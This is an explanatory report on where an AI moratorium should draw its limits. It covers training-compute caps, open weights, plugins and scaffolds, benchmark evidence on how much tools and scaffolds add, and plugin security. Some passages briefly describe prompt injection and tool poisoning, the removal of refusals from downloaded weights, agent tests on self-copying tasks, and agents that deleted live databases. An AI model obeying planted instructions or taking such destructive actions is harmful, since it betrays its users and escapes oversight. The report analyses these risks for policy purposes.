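# Where an AI moratorium should draw its line: plugins, open model weights and the point at which to stop

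## What is an AI moratorium, and which of its limits are disputed?

An AI moratorium is a binding halt on developing or releasing a defined class of AI systems. It can be temporary, which most people call a pause, or indefinite, lasting until some authority decides that the conditions for lifting it have been met. Supporters want one because they think AI companies may soon build systems that nobody knows how to control, and that no company will stop alone while its competitors carry on. Opponents reply that a national halt would delay benefits in fields such as medicine and education while other countries kept building, as Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* argued in 2023.

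A moratorium is a stronger measure than slowing AI down. According to the forum post *Deconfusing Pauses*, a moratorium aims at long-term prevention and would need unprecedented international cooperation, while slowing buys time and can work through ordinary regulation and economic measures. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett (2023) divides past halts on technologies into those that soon ended, such as the voluntary 1974 halt on recombinant DNA research, and those that lawmakers later turned into indefinite bans.

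Whoever drafts a moratorium has to define what it covers. This is hard because an AI model passes through several stages, and often several owners, before it has any effect in the world.

### How a model reaches its users

A modern AI model is a file of numbers called weights, and a large model has many billions of them. To train a language model, the developer starts with random weights. A cluster of chips then computes the model's prediction of what comes next in a stretch of text, compares it with the real continuation, and adjusts the weights very slightly to improve the prediction. After an enormous number of repetitions, the model predicts text well and has also learned a good deal about the world. Engineers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

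After this stage, a model continues text, which is of limited use. The developer then does post-training, which is further training on good answers and graded attempts. This teaches the model to follow instructions, work through problems and refuse some requests. Post-training also changes the weights, and anyone who has the weights can do more of it, including training that removes the refusals.

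A company can release a model in two ways. It can keep the weights on its own computers and sell access, running the model there for each request and sending back the output. Running a finished model is called inference, and it doesn't change the weights. With this kind of release, the company can monitor what customers do, cut some of them off, or quickly withdraw the model. Alternatively, the company can publish the weights for anyone to download. People often call this open-sourcing, but "open weights" is more exact, because open source in the strict sense would also require the training code and data. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't shut off their copies.

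Finally, someone connects the finished model to other software. A plugin is software that lets the model use an outside service, such as a search engine, a code runner or a bank account. A scaffold is software that prompts the model repeatedly, stores its notes and gives it tools, so that it can work through a long task as an agent.

A government could place a ban at any of these points. It could stop the construction of data centres, forbid training runs above a certain size, or outlaw particular kinds of post-training. It could require approval before release, or allow hosted models but prohibit open weights. It could also restrict only what people may connect to a model during inference. An earlier ban applies to fewer parties, because only a few companies can pay for the largest training runs, while anybody with a laptop can write a plugin. But an earlier ban is also less precise, because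 nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

### The proposals, 2023 to 2026

The best-known proposals have targeted the training stage. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", which OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. They did not call for a halt to AI development in general. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures.

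"More powerful" is too loose a term for a legal boundary. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggests using training compute as a proxy, so that a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, and exempts systems already on the market. Elsewhere it describes the request as a pause on models "larger than GPT-4", but a larger model is not necessarily more powerful. Brookings asked which metric would define size, who would measure it, and whether the ban would also cover related techniques that let developers build powerful AI with smaller systems or less training.

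In September 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good, hosted a debate about pausing AI on the Effective Altruism Forum. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023) recounts that the participants all thought AI was dangerous but could not agree on what "pause" meant, whether one was possible, or whether it would help. Their positions ranged from a total stop to no pause at all, and much of the argument was about when a pause should begin. The organisers found nobody willing to argue for the six-month pause the letter had requested.

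The participants roughly agreed on what a working pause would involve. Governments would ban models trained with more compute than GPT-4, enforce the ban by monitoring high-performance chips, and refuse to export those chips to countries that stayed out. Smaller models and novel uses of models would face no restrictions or, at most, a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration. The participants therefore agreed on limits to training, but on few firm rules for what happens to a model afterwards. Nora Belrose, who argued against any pause, expected developers to get round even the training rule, for instance with models that have fewer parameters (roughly, weights) than GPT-4 but make better use of them.

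The institute's next major appeal, the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, dropped the comparison with GPT-4. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which the organisers describe as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The prohibition has no fixed end date and would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Prince Harry, Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon among the first signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* describes the signatories as the broadest group yet to sign an open letter on AI safety, and counted more than 50,000 signatures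 by the end of October 2025.

The 2023 letter defined its limit by reference to a known model, while the 2025 statement defines its limit by an ability that no system yet had. The later definition avoids the problem of measuring size, but it does not settle how an inspector would recognise a forbidden project before somebody completes it.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a moratorium bill in the US Congress. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would combine a permanent prohibition with a temporary pause on advanced development. Other senators were negotiating a milder bill that month. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI firms a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. This power is weaker than a moratorium because development continues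 until an official acts. But the official still needs a definition of "unsafe", so the drafting problem is much the same.

### Two other measures called moratoria

Newspapers and legislators also use "moratorium" for two policies that do not directly ban any AI system. The Effective Altruism Forum's tag page *AI moratorium* mixes these meanings. It defines the topic as a temporary or permanent pause on AI capabilities research, but the posts under it cover the superintelligence ban, a bill against data centres, and a Senate vote on state regulation.

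Data-centre moratoria stop construction. In March 2026 Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the US Senate. It would cover any site whose owner uses it to develop or operate AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts that has either liquid cooling or racks built to take 20 kilowatts or more. No such site could be built or upgraded until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly ended the halt. By June 2026, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud*, 14 states had considered such a halt. Maine's legislature had passed one, but the governor vetoed it because it lacked an exemption for a single project. The following month New York's governor imposed the first statewide halt by suspending state environmental permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more for one year, according to Linklaters'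 *New York becomes first U.S. state*.

Many of the motives here are local concerns about electricity bills, water and noise. A company could also keep training any model it liked in its existing data centres. But the Sanders bill does connect to the wider argument. One of its conditions for lifting the halt is a law requiring the federal government to review and approve AI products before release, and its findings quote both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement.

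The other usage is nearly the opposite of a pause. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year "AI moratorium" under which states would have had to stop enforcing their own AI laws or lose federal broadband money. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). President Trump then pursued the same end by executive order in December 2025, directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Six months later states were still passing more of them, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The Senate draft that Stan describes contains both an override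 and a power to block models. A politician who "supports an AI moratorium" may therefore want to pause AI or to stop states from regulating it.

### Manheim's three open questions

*What's in a Pause?* (Manheim, 2023), from the September 2023 debate, is the clearest short statement of what remains in dispute. David Manheim, a policy researcher, complained that people were arguing for and against a policy that had no details. He thought that nobody could monitor or enforce an immediate temporary pause, and that a halt by one company or country would not be credible and would favour the least responsible developers. In his view, the moratorium worth discussing was a multilateral agreement among countries and international corporations.

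He then listed the activities he thought nearly everyone would exempt from such a ban. Current systems would stay in use, and academics could keep studying current models. Safety research would continue as long as it did not involve building dangerous systems. Developers could go ahead with any system they had reasonably shown to be low-risk, although he admitted it was unclear how they would show this.

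He firmly ruled out some things, such as a self-driving system that targets pedestrians, or models that would help develop weapons in breach of existing treaties. He also ruled out any model that might prove to be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "black ball", an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. In his view, most critics of a moratorium agree that nobody should build dangerous systems and disagree only about "where the line belongs". He divided that disagreement into three questions: whether a moratorium should allow "arbitrary plugins", whether it should ban "open-sourcing models", and when development has to stop.

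All three worried him, but he declined to answer them, saying that diplomats and technical experts would have to negotiate the answers. He also didn't define his terms. "Open-sourcing" is fairly clear, since the dispute is about published weights, but "arbitrary plugins" is harder to interpret. The more useful reading is plugins that anyone may write and connect without prior approval of what they do, which makes the choice one between an open market in tools and some kind of gatekeeper. If the phrase meant every plugin, the question would be whether a model may even look something up, which hardly anyone wants to forbid. "When do we need to stop?" is also ambiguous, because the answer could be a date or the kind of system at which development must halt.

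Manheim was more specific about how the rules would work. He wanted standards that classify future models as unacceptable, high-risk or low-risk, much as the European Union's AI Act does for applications of AI. Governments would ban unacceptable models, require approval for high-risk ones, and let developers deploy the rest. Because new technology would soon make any fixed list outdated, a standing body would classify the models. Each ban would be indefinite, but the body could relax it once safety experts agreed that a given type of system was safe enough.

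His most concrete proposal covered the years before such a body exists. He wanted every country to immediately pass a law that, from 2025, would ban training or deploying any system larger than GPT-4 unless an international regulator with the power to reject it had reviewed it. If governments failed to set up the regulator, the ban would apply to every system above that size, so companies that wanted to build larger models would have a reason to want the regulator. In the meantime, he wanted countries to monitor the development and deployment of anything larger than GPT-3, the predecessor of GPT-4, with training data registered and expected capabilities stated in advance.

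Manheim wrote in the post that he could not support any concrete proposal for a pause then available, because the criteria, political backing and means of enforcement were all missing. Yet in a comment evidently by him under Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), he objected that he did want larger and more dangerous models stopped immediately, "as a prelude to a global moratorium". These positions are consistent if he rejected a standalone pause but accepted a stop that leads into permanent oversight.

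A commenter on *What's in a Pause?* pointed out that some of Manheim's evidence of present danger came from special-purpose models, such as one that could design chemical weapons, which a pause on the largest language models would not cover. Manheim replied that both problems require governments to track computing power. That is a fair point about monitoring, but a ban on systems larger than GPT-4 would still not cover a small chemistry model.

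### What has happened to his assumptions

There was less agreement on leaving current systems alone than Manheim believed, even at the time. Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, pointed out that some staff at Conjecture, an AI safety company, had argued for withdrawing GPT-4. They argued that nobody yet knew what people could get out of it with scaffolding, or what dangerous insights might come from studying its workings more closely. Bensinger, who favoured a global halt of several decades, cared less about withdrawal than about keeping the option to ban systems of GPT-4's scale later, because better algorithms could make the same amount of compute dangerous. He also doubted that safety research should have a permanent exemption, since work on understanding models may also show how to make them more capable. Manheim partly conceded that there was disagreement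 about current systems. In reflections that Alexander quotes, he wrote of having discovered "a non-trivial group" that wanted to go back to before GPT-4 for safety reasons.

Newer models have weakened the assumption more than Bensinger did. In September 2023 GPT-4 was about the strongest model anyone could use, so "leave current systems alone" and "allow nothing beyond GPT-4" described the same line. They no longer do, because developers have since released many models more capable than GPT-4. A government that enacted the trigger law today would have to either withdraw products that people use every day or move the line up to the current frontier, which would give up most of what the 2023 proposal was for. The limit would also be hard to word, because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or training compute when it released the model.

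The start date has also passed. By 2025, no country had enacted the trigger law, and no international body existed to review models and reject them. Manheim also singled out AutoGPT, a 2023 program that let a language model set and pursue its own subtasks, as the kind of system that needed special monitoring and human oversight. Companies now sell agents as a standard product, so a rule he wrote for an unusual case would now cover a large part of the industry.

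His three questions have aged better than his exclusions, partly because none of them mentions a particular model.

### How the three lines depend on each other

These questions need to be settled together, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and a company stops at 9 × 10^25. Evaluators test the finished model by itself and find nothing alarming, so the regulator lets the company deploy it, and the company publishes the weights. One person who downloads them uses a little post-training to remove the model's refusals. Another writes a scaffold that keeps the model working on a single goal for days, and a third connects it to a code runner and a payment account. The assembled system can do things for which the regulator would have banned a larger model, even though nobody has exceeded the training limit.

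A rule requiring approval for plugins would not help much here, because the model runs on private machines and no provider controls its access to tools. If the company had not released the weights, it could have refused the connection or shut the model down when the trouble started. A plugin rule therefore relies heavily on a rule about open weights.

The training limit depends on the rules for both plugins and open weights. If every model above some modest size stays on its developer's servers, a regulator can risk a fairly high limit, because it can still respond if a model proves more dangerous than expected. If developers may publish weights, the limit has to allow for whatever anyone might later add to the model, including methods not yet invented. Supporters of a moratorium can take this as a reason to set the limit low, while opponents can take it as a reason to give up on limits,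 since one low enough to be safe might also forbid many harmless and useful models. Who has the better case depends a good deal on how much plugins and scaffolds add to a finished model.

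## How much can plugins and tools add to a finished model?

A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. By itself it can't look up a train time, run a program or pay a bill. A plugin lets it do these things by passing messages between the model and ordinary software.

### How a model uses a plugin

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether there is a train to Leeds before nine tomorrow. The application sends the model the question and a description of each tool it can use: the tool's name, what it does and which inputs it needs. A timetable tool might need two stations and a time. To use it, the model writes the tool's name and the inputs in an agreed format. This request is only text, so the application has to read it and pass the inputs to the railway company's computer, which looks up the trains. The application then adds the result to the text the model reads,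 and the model either answers the question or writes another request.

The outside software carries out all the actions, so whoever runs that software can log a request, refuse it or ask a person to confirm it.

A model needs training to write these requests reliably. Early researchers trained a model on each tool. Developers now include a lot of tool use in post-training, and a current model can usually use a tool it wasn't trained on by working from its description. Much of what a new plugin seems to add is therefore a skill the finished model already has.

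A scaffold, which recent papers mostly call a harness, runs this exchange repeatedly. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the scaffold also manages the model's context, the text the model can process at one time. The context has a maximum length, so on a long task the scaffold has to drop or summarise some of the text, and the choice of what to drop or summarise can affect the result more than any tool.

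### From ChatGPT plugins to agents

OpenAI introduced plugins for ChatGPT in March 2023. Outside companies wrote them, and users switched on the ones they wanted. AutoGPT, the program that Manheim singled out, appeared at about the same time. It gave GPT-4 access to the internet, and in April 2023 it was the top trending project on the code-sharing site GitHub. But the agents of that year were weak. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of four of them on tasks that an AI system might have to do to copy itself and survive unaided. The agents could generally do the easiest tasks, such as finding a password in a file system, but none managed to create a Bitcoin wallet.

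OpenAI retired the original plugins in 2024, but the idea spread. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for tool descriptions, requests and results. A developer who previously might have needed five connectors to make a calendar work with five assistants could now write one for every compatible assistant. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all adopted the protocol in 2025. Anyone can put a connector online without approval, although a company can still restrict what its own product will connect to. So the "arbitrary plugins" that Manheim asked about in 2023 are now ordinary.

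In October 2025 Anthropic added agent skills, which are folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that a model opens when a task needs them. A skill might only explain how a particular company wants its expense reports done, without connecting the model to anything new.

Agents are now a mainstream product. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, announces the company's newest models, which are available through ChatGPT Work, the coding agent Codex and a service for outside developers. OpenAI's September announcement of the previous version, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a model that operates a computer to fill in online forms, update customer records and organise calendars. This kind of computer use can replace many plugins, because it works with almost any website or program that a person can use.

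### Measuring the gain in training compute

Davidson and colleagues wanted to compare improvements that researchers had measured on very different tests. They chose training compute as the common unit and defined the compute-equivalent gain of an improvement in four steps:

1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with compute C, and measure its performance.
2. Add the improvement, and measure the performance again.
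3. Estimate C′, the training compute with which a plain model would reach the higher performance.
4. Divide: the gain is C′/C.

A gain of 5 on a test means the improvement helped as much as training with five times the compute would have. The paper's figures come from other people's published results, and most of them are lower bounds. For example, if a small model with a tool beats a plain model trained with twenty times the compute, the gain is more than 20.

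Most of the improvements the paper covers had gains above 5. WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to use a web browser, had a gain of about 13 at answering questions at length. The extra training used around 0.01% as much compute as the original training. LATS, an agent scaffold that tries several approaches to a problem and returns to the promising ones, had a gain of more than 10 on a programming test. GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting. LATS changed no weights, but it used about 80 times as much inference compute, which a cap on training compute would not count.

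Toolformer gives the numbers needed to estimate how much compute it takes to teach a finished model to use tools. Researchers took a model of about 6 billion parameters that had needed 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, and trained it further to use a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translator and a calendar. This took 2,000 steps, each with 128 passages of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total is 2,000 × 128 × 1,024 × 6 billion × 6, or roughly 10^19 FLOP, which is less than a thousandth of the original training compute.

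With its tools, the model beat GPT-3 at factual questions, arithmetic and questions about dates. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train and the model took 1.5 × 10^22, so the tools helped at least as much as increasing its training compute about 21 times.

This number can't be applied to a moratorium's compute limit, for several reasons. If it could, the hypothetical company that stops at 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under its limit of 10^26, would have the equivalent of a training run 21 times as large. That would be about 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP, more than eighteen times the limit.

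The gain depends on the task. Having a translator did not make Toolformer better at translation, so its gain there was 1. The comparison with GPT-3 is also rough, because GPT-3 comes from a different family of models and its developers trained it on little data for its size. A more efficiently trained model might have matched Toolformer with less compute than GPT-3 used.

A calculator also does something that language models of that period learned very slowly from more text, so a high gain may only show that training was a poor way to get the ability. Davidson and colleagues had this problem with Minerva, a mathematics model, for which one method of estimating the gain gave 1,200,000. They call some of these estimates implausibly high and avoid extrapolating any gain to larger models. A model near today's limits can already do a lot of arithmetic without help.

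Finally, the conversion doesn't work when the plain model can't do the task at all. For example, a model with no internet connection can't send an email, however much compute is used to train it.

The 2023 figures do support a weaker claim, that small additions after training sometimes improved a model as much as ten or more times the training compute would have. This is the claim that matters most for a moratorium. Nobody can use the figures to calculate how much a given model will improve.

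### Better reasoning

Some additions help a model give better answers to problems it could already attempt. They might let it check a sum in code, run and debug a program it has written, or compare several solutions before choosing one.

Scaffolds for fixing software have produced some of the largest measured differences. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects results from a set of real bugs in open-source programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 68% of them with a scaffold designed for software work and 34% with a general-purpose one. For GPT-5 at its medium setting, the figures were 46% and 12%. Changing the scaffold made a difference of 34 percentage points for each model, while the two models differed by 22 points on either scaffold.

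Smaller gaps may be partly due to chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models on 15 customer-service tasks with four scaffolds. The choice of scaffold changed GPT-4o's score by as much as 0.267, or four tasks, but chance variation in a single run was about 0.133, or two tasks. Many published comparisons rely on only one or two runs of each combination, so a difference of a few points may mean very little.

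### New reach

Other additions let a model act on things it previously could not. Davidson and colleagues describe a chemistry agent that combined GPT-4 with web search, a code runner and a liquid-handling robot. Given a short instruction, such as to synthesise ibuprofen, the agent could look up a method, write code for the robot and instruct human helpers. Without these tools, GPT-4 could answer some chemistry questions but could not have made anything.

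This effect doesn't fade as models improve. A more capable model still can't act on outside systems without a connection, and it can do more with one. The effect is also hard to score, because the stakes depend mainly on what the plugin connects to. The model writes the same request whether the plugin opens a test account or a company's real bank account.

A code runner is a special case because a model can use it to make more tools. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles, gave GPT-6 Astra a closed computing environment to play a set of games in. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model wrote its own programs for each game. For one maze with guards, it wrote a route finder, then added a program for combat and another to predict where patrols would move. An official who had approved only the code-running plugin would in effect have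 approved all of these programs.

### Longer unattended work

An agent on a long task needs to remember what it has tried. The clearest recent evidence for this comes from the same games, which make up the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. In each game, the player sees a grid of coloured squares and a set of permitted actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. Models are scored on how many actions they need compared with people.

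The benchmark's standard setup is kept plain so that every company's model faces the same conditions. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the trouble to memory. The setup deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model kept having to work the game out again. OpenAI then reran the model, keeping its reasoning and summarising old material instead of cutting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

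ARC Prize now also publishes results with an adapted setup, which uses the memory features each company designed for its own model. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives both figures for two later models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, the first to reach 100%.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
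| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |

Moving from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra added 7.6 points on the standard setup. Better memory had added 37 points to GPT-6 Astra, and it cost less. ARC Prize spent about $26,000 on its best standard run and $19,000 on its best adapted one. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort, including none.

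The adapted setup changes how much of its own work the model can still see. It adds no search engine, code runner or other new connection, so these gaps don't measure what tools can do, though people sometimes cite them that way. Nobody can convert the gaps into training compute, as with Toolformer, because that would require knowing how scores on the standard setup rise with compute, and a score of 100% hides any further gain.

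There is also a fair dispute about whether the adapted setup adds ability or only removes a restriction on it. OpenAI trains and sells its models with access to their earlier reasoning, so in its account the low scores came from a handicapped product. ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that a standard setup without any company's special settings keeps the comparison fair. That is a good answer for ranking models, but a regulator who wants to know what customers will be able to do should give more weight to the adapted score.

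The developer's own setup may not be the best one either. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built a scaffold in which a model writes the rules of each game as a program, tests the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way, with its weights unchanged. The same model had scored 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. The comparison somewhat favours the new scaffold, because Zeng's team reran any game that scored below 80 with more reasoning effort and kept the better result. Anyone can also study the public games in advance. Still, reruns alone probably don't explain a 57-point gap.

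Outsiders can also do a lot with downloaded models. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) compressed an open-weight model to run on a single graphics card and connected it to the software behind Codex. The model kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. The best entry scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. One of the selected entries for each benchmark also used retrained weights, so the score doesn't measure the effect of the scaffold alone. Frieder credits the result to many choices in design, inference and training, none of them decisive on its own.

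### Do the gains shrink as models improve?

There is a serious argument that better models will stop needing scaffolds. Asking a model to think step by step once produced a gain of about 9 on some mathematics tests, but Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains when they repeated the estimate with more recent models. Developers have since trained models to reason this way without being prompted.

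Agents that fix software show a similar pattern. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, found that GPT-4o's reported results ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, which are much stronger, the range was only 73.2% to 77.6%. One scaffold in that range gives the model little more than a command line, yet it scored within a point of the best. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a test in which one model's score varied by 4.9 points across five scaffolds, while twelve models on one scaffold differed by 16.8. If that is typical, a moratorium should focus much more on models than on the software people attach to them.

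Other measurements from the same year don't fit this pattern. On a set of office tasks, *OfficePrism* (2026) found that the choice among five scaffolds typically moved a model's score by 8.6 points. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, reports differences of 20 points or more for Claude Opus 4.6 on command-line tasks, about as large as those between model generations. *PolyWorkBench* (2026), which tests long office tasks in several languages, found the widest range for Claude Opus 4.8, one of the strongest models. It completed 92.3% of the tasks with one scaffold and 69.8% with another, while the results of GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, varied by less than one point.

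*Harness-Bench* (2026) examined the question most directly, with ten models, seven scaffolds and 274 tasks. On a looser measure of success, the better models' scores varied less from scaffold to scaffold (a correlation of −0.73). On the share of tasks with full marks, there was almost no relation (+0.16). This could mean that a strong model can do most of a task with any reasonable scaffold but still needs a good one to complete it, though with only ten models this is a guess.

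Training may explain some of the conflict. A model trained with one scaffold can do badly with another, and *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites losses of up to 29 points. In *PolyWorkBench*, Claude Opus 4.8 did best with Claude Code, its own developer's scaffold, and worst with OpenAI's Codex. A wide range of scores may therefore show how much an unsuitable scaffold lowers performance, in which case outsiders could add little to what the developer has already shown. The best evidence against relying on this is the work by Zeng and colleagues, whose scaffold did far better than the developer's own settings.

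Gains in reasoning generally seem to shrink on any one kind of task as developers train the technique into the model or scores approach the maximum. They then reappear on harder tasks that nobody has trained for yet. The new reach that plugins and tools give a model doesn't shrink.

### What evaluators can learn before release

When a model passes a test of some dangerous skill, evaluators know it can do the task with that scaffold and those tools. A failure is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that these evaluators didn't get the model to do the task with the setups and budget they had. In July 2026, a careful official could have concluded from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% score that the model was bad at learning unfamiliar games.

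Evaluators can narrow this gap by testing the same models with several scaffolds. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends this because changing the scaffold reorders the models almost completely on some benchmarks. It also found that a new scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without raising its total. If a model completes half of a set of dangerous tasks with one scaffold and the other half with another, it scores 50% each time, even though it can do all of them. To judge safety, an official should therefore count every task the model completed with any setup, rather than average its scores.

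The tests should also include the developer's best scaffold, a code runner, and some tools that the model has never seen, since outside users will rely on its skill with unfamiliar tools. To test new reach, evaluators can give the model a mock bank or a sealed copy of the web and see whether it would be competent with the real one. But they can't list the services that people will connect to it two years later, or test it with scaffolds that nobody has invented yet.

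Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", meaning that protective measures should begin at a lower level of ability than the one evaluators think dangerous. This is sensible, but the evidence doesn't establish how large the buffer should be. For software work with strong models, a few points might be enough. For the ARC-AGI-3 games, the buffer would have had to cover a rise from 13% to 95% in one summer. A buffer that wide would also trigger protective measures for many models that never become dangerous. The size of the buffer matters most for open weights, because a developer can't withdraw them if the buffer proves too small.

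## Should a moratorium allow arbitrary plugins?

Anyone can write a plugin and offer it to the public, and many assistants let users connect it. A moratorium could leave this market alone or require people to get approval first. Which is better depends on the rule's purpose. Agents with plugins cause ordinary accidents, such as wrong payments and deleted files, which a country might want to regulate with or without a moratorium. The worry specific to a moratorium is that a permitted model, with the right additions, could do what the moratorium was meant to prevent. People often argue about both problems at once, but a rule that addresses one may do little about the other.

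### The case for restriction

Officials can only test a model with a few of the tools that people will eventually give it. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, counted 177,436 tools in public collections of connectors for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which makes about 15.7 billion possible pairs. Nearly all of the pairs are harmless, but some are risky even though each tool is fine by itself. For example, an agent that reads web pages can come across instructions that a stranger has planted there, an attack called prompt injection. This might lead the agent to give its user a wrong answer if it can only read, or to pay the stranger if it can also send money.

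Tools that change things have also become more common. Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, sorts tools into perception (reading data), reasoning (analysing it) and action (changing something outside the model, for example by editing a file or making a payment). Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% of use to 65%. Stein estimates use from downloads, though a downloaded tool may never be run, and most of the action tools do medium-stakes work such as editing files. But agents have already deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. An agent with only reasoning tools could have misled people about those databases but not deleted them.

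Supporters of restriction also point out that a model is approved once, but people keep adding tools and scaffolds to it, so it may be considerably more capable a year later. New tools also appear faster now that AI helps to write them. Programmers had AI assistance with 6% of new MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to an assistant, in January 2025 and with 62% by February 2026. This strengthens the argument for a gatekeeper, but it would also give the gatekeeper an enormous amount to check.

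### The case for permission

Opponents of restriction reply that a plugin is an ordinary program. A railway company's timetable service works the same way whether the request comes from a phone app or a language model. A law against unapproved plugins would have to define which programs are plugins, and almost any online service could be one. Agents that operate a computer can even use websites that their owners never intended for AI.

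Developers have built most modern software by connecting other people's programs. Phone makers review the apps in their stores and limit what each app can access, so supporters of restriction can answer that software already has gatekeepers. But on the web, anyone can put up a site without approval.

An open market also produces new tools quickly. Somebody published an unofficial connector for Google Calendar in December 2024. Anthropic added its own in April 2025 and OpenAI in August. Stein uses this example to show that regulators could watch public tools for early signs of what agents will soon do. A rule requiring prior approval might have left regulators with fewer public tools to watch.

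Enforcement is a bigger difficulty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes one of the strictest halts anyone has drafted. Yet it would leave small groups of AI chips unmonitored, up to the equivalent of 16 high-end chips costing about $500,000 in total. It calls monitoring home computers "certainly not morally desirable". The paper is concerned with training, but connecting a plugin takes far less computing power, so inspectors would find it even harder to detect.

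Supporters can reply that most people use hosted models, whose providers can refuse a connection, and that a rule covering most use is still worth having. This is a good argument about accidents but a weaker one about a moratorium's own purpose, because someone determined to assemble a prohibited system would use downloaded weights on a private machine.

Opponents also say that existing law covers the harmful acts. Fraud and computer break-ins are crimes even when someone uses an agent to commit them. Manheim, who wants a moratorium, partly agrees. In *What's in a Pause?* he calls on governments to enforce the laws they already have and rejects "the AI did it" as an excuse for foreseeable misuse. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) argues that policy should focus on the point "where model outputs become action", since the companies providing access can often detect and stop abuse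 most cheaply.

Existing law is hard to rely on because courts usually act after the damage, and a fine is useful only if somebody can pay it. Supporters of a moratorium fear harm too great for anyone to compensate. But a register of plugins probably wouldn't prevent that harm either. A model that could cause a catastrophe with an approved web browser and an approved code runner is too dangerous to permit, and forbidding more plugins would not make it safe.

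### How secure are today's plugins?

The security research is mostly about MCP servers. An early study, from 2025, scanned 1,899 open-source servers, of which 343 were official and 1,556 came from the community. As *From Legacy Documentation to OSCAL* (2026) reports, 7.2% had general security vulnerabilities and 14.4% had ordinary kinds of bug. Another 5.5% showed tool poisoning, in which the description that tells a model how to use a tool also carries hidden instructions. (These groups may overlap.)

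Later research confirmed flaws in particular servers. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) found previously unknown vulnerabilities in 67 servers, and all of these vulnerabilities are now listed in the public catalogue of software flaws. *Exposed by Design* (August 2026) audited servers running on the open internet, identifying 640 and fully testing 414. Of the vulnerabilities it found, 68 were formally registered. These figures don't give the share of unsafe servers, because one server can have several flaws and a flaw can go unregistered.

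Agent skills have a similar problem. According to *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), community sites collect third-party skills without requiring a security review. Any scripts in a skill run with the agent's permissions.
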